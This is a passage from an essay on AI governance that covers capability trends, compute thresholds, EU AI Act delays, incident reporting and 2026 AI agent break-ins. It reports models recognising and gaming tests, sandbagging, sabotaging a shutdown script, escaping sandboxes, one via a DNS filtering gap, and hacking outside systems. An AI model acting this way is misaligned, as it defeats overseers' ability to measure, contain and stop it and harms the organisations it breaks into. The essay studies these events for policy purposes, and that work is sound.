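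Shah and colleagues draw partly on a search of the history of technology by Katja Grace and others. It found several cases in which a technology gained more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure, but few for such an extensive search. Shah and colleagues expect jumps to be especially rare in a field with thousands of researchers, because after a breakthrough on one part of the problem, the other parts still limit progress.

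Broad test scores have also been fairly predictable. One study predicted models' average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of those models' computing power. Another extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power and missed by up to 20 points, a large error when judging whether a model can do something dangerous.

Scores on single tasks jump more often, though rarely by more than 50 points. Some of the jumps come from the scoring, which can turn a steady improvement in skill into a sharp rise in the score. If a task takes 30 steps and any mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about 4 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 21 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 74 per cent of the time.

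Shah and colleagues admit that this explanation only partly helps their case, because people often care about the score more than the underlying skill. A break-in that takes 30 steps either works or fails, so defenders would experience a jump even if a researcher could show that the underlying skill had improved smoothly.

They take threshold effects more seriously than any other argument for future jumps. For instance, a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They still expect the effect to be small, since other fields have thresholds too and rarely make discontinuous progress. They worry more that somebody outside a laboratory will find a technique that greatly improves models already in public use, because users would have access to the new abilities before anyone had tested those abilities for safety.

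Most of the studies they rely on cover models from before late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Data on later models provide a tougher test.

### Recent trends in capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. By then the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached roughly a human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon grows about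 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The change of pace in Epoch AI's index in April 2024 fits this picture. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes came around the time companies turned to reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because companies have not trained their models for such conditions.

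The sharpest break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small set of test data.

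This loss also missed most of the progress that OpenAI's models made before 2026. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's December article, lists losses alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Epoch's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. An official who watched only the loss would have seen a nearly flat line for three years and then a sudden drop, even though the index climbed steadily, and faster from 2024.

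Lewis (2026) is more sceptical, and argues in *General capability* that researchers cannot establish whether a new model was a leap or a small step. This is because no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. METR's chart gives equal space to a rise from one hour to two and a rise from 40 hours to 80, but nobody knows whether these are equal improvements. This is a good objection to reading too much into the shape of a curve, but it matters less to a hospital that wants to know whether a model can break into its records, because the hospital can test that directly.

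Anthropic's Mythos Preview is probably the best recent candidate for a jump in a single release. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that the model represented more than eight months of progress in two months. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the earlier trend on its index. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead by this measure. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored within about a point of the earlier trend.

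The same essay calculated that if the time horizon began to double every month, which its author thought unlikely, models would be able to do tasks that take a person 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of about a work week is far below that, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. One release well ahead of the trend did not mean that later releases would be too.

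Measurement has become less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. This matters because Dror's condition covers the means of dealing with a problem as well as the problem, and tests are among AI regulators' main means.

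### Why limits on computing power lose track of capability

Regulators' other main tool is a threshold on the amount of computation used in training. California's S.B. 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Both thresholds are easy to write into law, and a company can estimate in advance whether a training run will exceed them.

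In December, Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically estimated more. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models under California's definition. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, so they don't omit that later stage of training. A reply to that post points out that the most capable models could still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

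Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI places models on a common capability scale, adds data on how much computation each one took to train, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from extra computation and how much from better software. Shah and colleagues cite an older estimate that the computation needed for a given result halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an improvement of about 2.8 times a year.

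The difference between the two rates affects how long a legal limit stays effective. Suppose training a model with a given capability takes 10^26 operations today. At the older rate it would take 10^25 in about 27 months, and at the newer rate in about 15. A fixed limit can therefore fail to cover the capability even if training efficiency improves gradually.

A legislature could let an agency lower the limit regularly, but cutting it tenfold every 15 months would soon make it apply to many small, harmless models, whose developers would have good reason to object. A limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, and Lorica notes that they could also use the time to find better training methods.

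Better algorithms could also let a dangerous project escape a treaty's chip monitoring, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. From Anthropic's figures, backslashN suspects that unmonitored chips may already be enough for such a project, or soon will be. Computing power is still useful for deciding which companies to look at first, but a rule that relies on it alone gets weaker every year.

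### Automated AI research

The main proposed source of a jump is AI that does AI research. Better models would speed up work on still better ones, which would speed it up further. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that this would cause a large jump relative to calendar time. Such a jump would not violate their assumption, since the models' own research would count as an input, but a legislature would still have to deal with the sudden change.

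They use a standard growth model to ask whether the process would keep accelerating. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort put into improving it:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to A. Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. One estimate of λ/β for computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Across four other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

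If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the fifth takes about 19 months with a ratio of 0.83 and about 7 months with a ratio of 1.2. We cannot tell from existing estimates which ratio is closer to the truth. Leaving out experiments that need a lot of computing power makes the model's growth estimates too high, while holding the stock of chips fixed makes them too low.

AI can speed up research before it takes over all of it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this, although METR agreed that the risk from the models it covered was very low. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using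 the newer model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The experiment tested only one task, making a training script run faster, where success is easy to measure.

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It may have found that AI was doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate, the most important one in the debate. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

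An eightfold increase in code is compatible with a much smaller increase in progress, because coding is only part of research. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes up half of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. The formula also suggests how a jump could come from steady progress. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times faster than people:

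| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating 90 per cent of research makes it nine times faster, and going from 90 to 99 per cent adds far more speed than the first 90 points did. The speed-up would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power. That waiting time can be counted as part of the share of research that AI leaves unchanged.

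Judgement seems likely to be among the last parts of AI research to be automated. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. This is fairly good evidence that people still limit the pace of AI research. It is weaker evidence that they will do so for long, because METR rated newer models as borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

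### Gradual change that nobody chose

Even if AI capabilities improve smoothly, governments could still face sudden problems. A forger can get steadily better for years while every shop refuses the counterfeit banknotes, and the police have little to do until the notes are good enough to pass.

Smooth change could also end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies through ordinary decisions to use AI, without a jump in capabilities or a plot by AI systems. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also need human work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

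If AI replaces most human work, this second source of influence weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to please its citizens than one that taxes their wages. Students stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes employers more dependent on AI. The effects also spread between systems, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

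If labour's share of national income fell by one percentage point a year, it would drop from 60 per cent to 30 per cent in 30 years without any year standing out. People might get richer for much of that time, so the usual economic statistics would look healthy. Kulveit and colleagues think that the end point could be irreversible and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI system obey its owner would not help, because the owners' incentives drive the process.

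This is a problem for incrementalism even if nothing happens suddenly. Lindblom counted on watchdogs to notice a neglected harm and bargain for a correction. In this scenario they may notice the harm, but the harm is the loss of the power to bargain. For example, workers can't use a strike to threaten an employer who no longer needs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but people have historically organised against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Resistance might slow the use of AI, reverse it in some countries or split the world into regions that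 treat it very differently.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure from one system would undermine resistance in another. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but little reason to expect them to succeed. Their success may depend on when they start, because workers and voters have more leverage while companies and governments still depend on them.

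The reply also implies that governments can rely less on continuity. Jedlička argues that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, much as a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank by sending its customers to withdraw their money. A government could then face mass protests or a panic over jobs in a year when no model had done anything unusual.

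## Whether feedback arrives in time to correct AI policy

A government can cope with a sudden problem if it finds out quickly and can act on what it learns. In the delay formula, L is the whole time between the start of the trouble and a working correction. It is the sum of four delays: the time it takes for a harm or warning to appear, for somebody to notice and report it, for a government to decide what to do, and for the decision to take effect. These delays have different causes, so a measure that shortens one may not shorten the others.

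### Four delays in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about 63 months later. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for models that people could use for almost anything. Legislators added those rules later, largely in response to events, so they are a good test of how quickly policy responds to feedback.

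| Delay | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Until a clear warning appeared | Proposal to the release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 19 months |
| Until legislators took it up | To the European Parliament's vote for duties on such models, June 2023 | 7 months |
| Until they decided | To final approval by the member states, May 2024 | 11 months |
| Until the Commission could enforce the decision | To August 2026 | 26 months |

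The lengths of the first two delays are approximate, because some governments had raised general-purpose systems in the negotiations a year before ChatGPT. Legislators chose the last delay, which is the longest and lasted more than twice as long as the bargaining that produced the final text. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines for another year, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The wait gave companies and a new regulator time to prepare.

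METR's time horizon gives the formula a doubling time of about 6.4 months over the whole record and about 3.6 months by November 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on the slower figure. It found that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from tasks of under 10 minutes a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of less than about 7.6 months.

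| Time until correction | Growth if capability doubles every 6.4 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 63 months (the whole process) | about 900 times | about 185,000 times |
| 26 months (the last delay alone) | about 17 times | about 150 times |
| 5 months | about 1.7 times | about 2.6 times |

The slower rate better describes what happened between 2021 and 2026. The faster rate suggests what a law proposed today might face, but only if the current pace lasts five years, which nobody can guarantee.

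These figures measure the length of tasks. A model that can handle a task 900 times as long is not 900 times as harmful, and safeguards improved over the same period. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that a law written around the abilities of current models will be badly out of date by the time anyone can enforce it. The Commission's proposal was already becoming outdated when Parliament amended it. A legislature therefore can't rely on passing a new law for each correction.

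### Corrections once a law exists

The EU spent much of the 63 months creating a regulator and its powers, which it does not have to do again. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order changes, and fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing to supply information is itself punishable.

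The Commission soon had reason to use these powers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that within weeks the Commission sent leading developers its first formal demands, which covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

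In November the Commission asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their practices since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

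Nearly five months after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the Commission had asked good questions but ordered no correction. Passing a new law would take far longer, but even in five months, capability grows by a factor of about 2.6 at the faster doubling rate.

Three things could lengthen the delay again. First, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Second, some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If courts agree, the Commission could finish its inquiry and have no power to order anything. Third, an open letter that Uuk summarises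 warns that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check.

The EU can also change the law itself. In 2026 it passed a package of amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that added one rule quickly and postponed others. In January the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after its Grok tool produced manipulated sexual images. The package's ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December, within eleven months. The package also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The ban had three advantages that are rarely all present for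 risks from frontier models: the harm was obvious, hardly anyone defended the images, and a suitable bill was already going through Parliament.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that even after a regulation is in force, its most important effects may not appear until much later, once companies have adapted to it. To find out whether the first step worked, a regulator then has to wait through the first two delays again.

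### Incident reporting

Legal duties to report incidents shorten the second delay, the time between a warning and officials hearing of it. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with such duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's 15-day deadline under S.B. 53 is much shorter than any period in the EU's timeline.

A reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. S.B. 53 treats a developer's loss of control over a model as reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone can fall outside that definition. The law did not cover OpenAI's incident, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI asked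 California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI did notify the EU of the incident under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

The California gap is fairly typical of definitions written before the first case. Small steps can fix this kind of mistake, because the legislature now knows what it left out and the company it would regulate agrees.

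Even reports that arrive promptly can be slow to reach legislators. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. A legislator who depends on the summary could wait a year to learn of an incident that officials knew about within 15 days.

Aviation also suggests a way to shorten the first delay. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. If a technology causes one serious accident and ten near misses every five years, officials who count near misses as well as accidents receive evidence about every six months instead of every five years. S.B. 53's injury requirement excludes most near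 misses involving loss of control.

### Testing before release and evaluators inside companies

Testing a model before release can reveal a risk before it causes harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Government institutes do similar work. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and published their findings. The institutes' access to models depends largely on agreements with developers. The American order of June 2026 keeps this access voluntary and allows up to 30 days for testing before release. A month is enough to run many tests but leaves little time to redesign a model that fails them.

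Government access that starts 30 days before a release may also come too late, because the government can miss everything a model does before then. The summer's break-ins happened while companies were testing models internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

Placing outside evaluators inside the companies could close part of this gap. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

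A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report its findings. Embedded evaluators may greatly shorten the time until somebody outside the company notices a problem, but they have no direct effect on how long a government takes to decide or act. They also depend on the company's permission, and redactions can matter a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

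Companies also monitor their own AI agents, and after METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system in October, OpenAI extended its coverage.

### Why test results can mislead

Fast feedback is of little use if it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what they do afterwards. Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. A model can often pass a multiple-choice exam by exploiting shortcuts in the questions, which makes it look more capable than it is.

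Other tests miss faults that appear only with real users. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Testers also cannot try every wording of a request. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it.

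A more serious problem arises when a model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined this using 1,000 transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent by chance. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. They also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed.

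Test results become hard to interpret if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of all tests. In 50 tests, they have about a 36 per cent chance of observing none.

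Suppose the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests and is otherwise the same. The observed rate falls to 0.5 per cent. A regulator comparing the two versions would conclude that the developer had removed three-quarters of the problem, when only the model's ability to spot a test had improved. Trial and error depends on being able to tell whether the last change helped, and this measurement would lead the regulator to favour a change that didn't.

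Testers can build tests from records of real use, plant hidden faults to see how many they catch, and compare test results with monitoring after release. The comparison is probably the best check because it uses the system's behaviour after release, but waiting for that evidence loses some of the advantage of testing early.

### How much evidence to wait for

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and researchers disagree about which mistake is worse.

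*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that governments should wait for strong evidence of the risks before adopting highly committal policies. In particular, they should know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what already exists. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison that any chemistry textbook describes, restricting the chatbot achieves little. The paper also proposes a blueprint that would match policies to different conditions in advance, an idea similar to if-then commitments.

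One practical argument for the case is that bad rules are hard to remove. Governor Newsom relied partly on the case when he vetoed S.B. 1047, arguing that California's approach should rest on empirical evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. A government that waits for proof therefore lets the companies it might regulate decide how long it waits. Companies may also have a reason not to write dangers down, since an engineer's email about a fault can help a plaintiff win a lawsuit against the company.

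They also argue that the available evidence favours familiar harms that are easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger's record looked good through nine completed missions, until it broke up in 1986. Lastly, they note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

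The argument from history is weaker than it looks. People remember tobacco because the danger turned out to be real, and a fair test would also count the feared harms that never happened. Industry ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The point about missing evidence is much stronger, because it holds even if everyone involved is honest.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rules differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and many require only disclosure, as nutrition labeling rules do. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models,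 outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

They answer the complaint that the measures are a burden by saying that major developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also respond to the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that heavier regulation was necessary.

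Supporters of evidence-based policy can accept most of this. Bommasani and his co-authors call for evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among researchers, concludes that governments could greatly help research by setting up ways for frontier developers to report evidence. A high standard of proof applies to policies that involve a large commitment, so a registration requirement should not have to meet it.

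The two sides disagree more about substantive rules, where each can point to real harm from the other's approach. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates, because the intervention stops working. Closing a border can keep out a disease before the first cases arrive, when little is known about it, but does much less once the disease is spreading inside the country. Someone who favours a high standard of evidence can reply that a country which closed its borders at every rumour would do itself serious harm over diseases that never spread.

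Process rules don't settle this disagreement, but they can shorten the wait. Writing them also requires some understanding, and California's definition of an incident left out the first important one. A legislature could reduce the remaining delay by deciding beforehand what finding would justify a substantive rule and giving an agency the power to apply it. Otherwise, even if the evidence arrives on time, a decision may take 11 months to make and 26 to take effect.

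## How much error AI governance can tolerate

A correction that takes three years can still succeed if people can live with the mistake in the meantime, which depends on the kind of mistake. People can reverse some errors and return roughly to where they started, while other errors are survivable but permanent. The worst errors would take away the ability to make further corrections, so nobody could use what they had learned.

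### Three classes of error

| Class of error | Example in AI | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Offering a hosted model that proves faulty, then withdrawing it | Yes |
| Survivable but irreversible | Publishing the weights of a model that proves dangerous | Companies have published many models, but people dispute whether any release was a serious error |
| Ends the ability to correct | Losing control of a system able to resist shutdown | No, this is an argued possibility |

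A company that hosts a model on its own computers can switch it off. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and users got them back 19 days later. OpenAI reversed a step of its own in July, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

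Withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. Someone who used it to steal a hospital's records still has them. A reversible decision can therefore have irreversible effects, and these may accumulate the longer a faulty model stays available.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. Safety training offers little protection once weights are public, because users can undo it by training the model further. Later that year, Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of LLaMA's successor for less than $200.

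The harm from releasing a model's weights can fade, even though the release can't be undone. A model that finds flaws in today's software will be less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because defences against them improve slowly. Publishing weights also has benefits, since outsiders can study the model and no company or government can take it away from them.

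A company that holds back a model can still publish it later, which gives it a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, that publishing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and that publishing any model brings 1 unit of benefit a month. Publishing now carries an expected harm of 10 units. If the company hosts the model for six months first, it gives up 6 units of benefit but can cancel the release if it discovers a danger. Leaving aside the benefits and harms of hosting, waiting is worthwhile only if six months of use would reveal that a dangerous model is dangerous more than 60 per cent of the time. The case for delay is therefore weak if nobody uses the time to look for faults.

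Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system that could keep people from stopping it. Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to switch it off, even when told to allow the shutdown. But the researchers controlled the computer and could have stopped o3 in other ways. A system in the worst class would have to defeat every means of stopping it, for example by copying itself out of its developers' reach. Yudkowsky assumes in his first-try argument that a superintelligence could do this. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, in which people lose the power to correct their institutions without any AI system resisting shutdown.

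### The agent incidents and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the attack on Hugging Face, the best known of the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

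Other cases became public gradually. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents hacked three organisations, and that in June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The Australian authorities learned of the Medicare incident only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. On 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

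OpenAI halted parts of its research in response. Straight after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and it checked each type of job before letting it restart. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company was still holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

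The company used the time to isolate its research jobs more strictly and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. It designed the new network controls so that a single breach would not let a model reach the internet. The monitoring alone takes about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

A month later, on 20 September, another model got out during a search task. OpenAI had routed its web traffic to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and used it to consult a public chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the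 run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI first stopped that run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run.

The most capable models are now trained and evaluated offline. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) describes the stored web that models use instead of the live internet. Before training resumed, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists ways they found to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have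 been separate.

OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research jobs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a halt that takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the models' output if the system itself breaks down.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop a job. On 20 September, up to 168 minutes passed between the escape and the manual stop. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt that worked in 35 seconds, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the escape, with almost all of that time spent noticing the problem. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious, and staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they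 should pause the job. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job now halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Whether the incidents show resilience or thin margins

On the reassuring reading, people absorbed these errors and learned from them. The known damage was limited. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents gathered data from American government websites in ways nobody had asked for, but apparently disclosed nothing that was not already public. OpenAI could stop its most advanced work for 11 days and restart it with better controls. This resembles Lindblom's trial and revised trial, and it happened much faster than any law could have.

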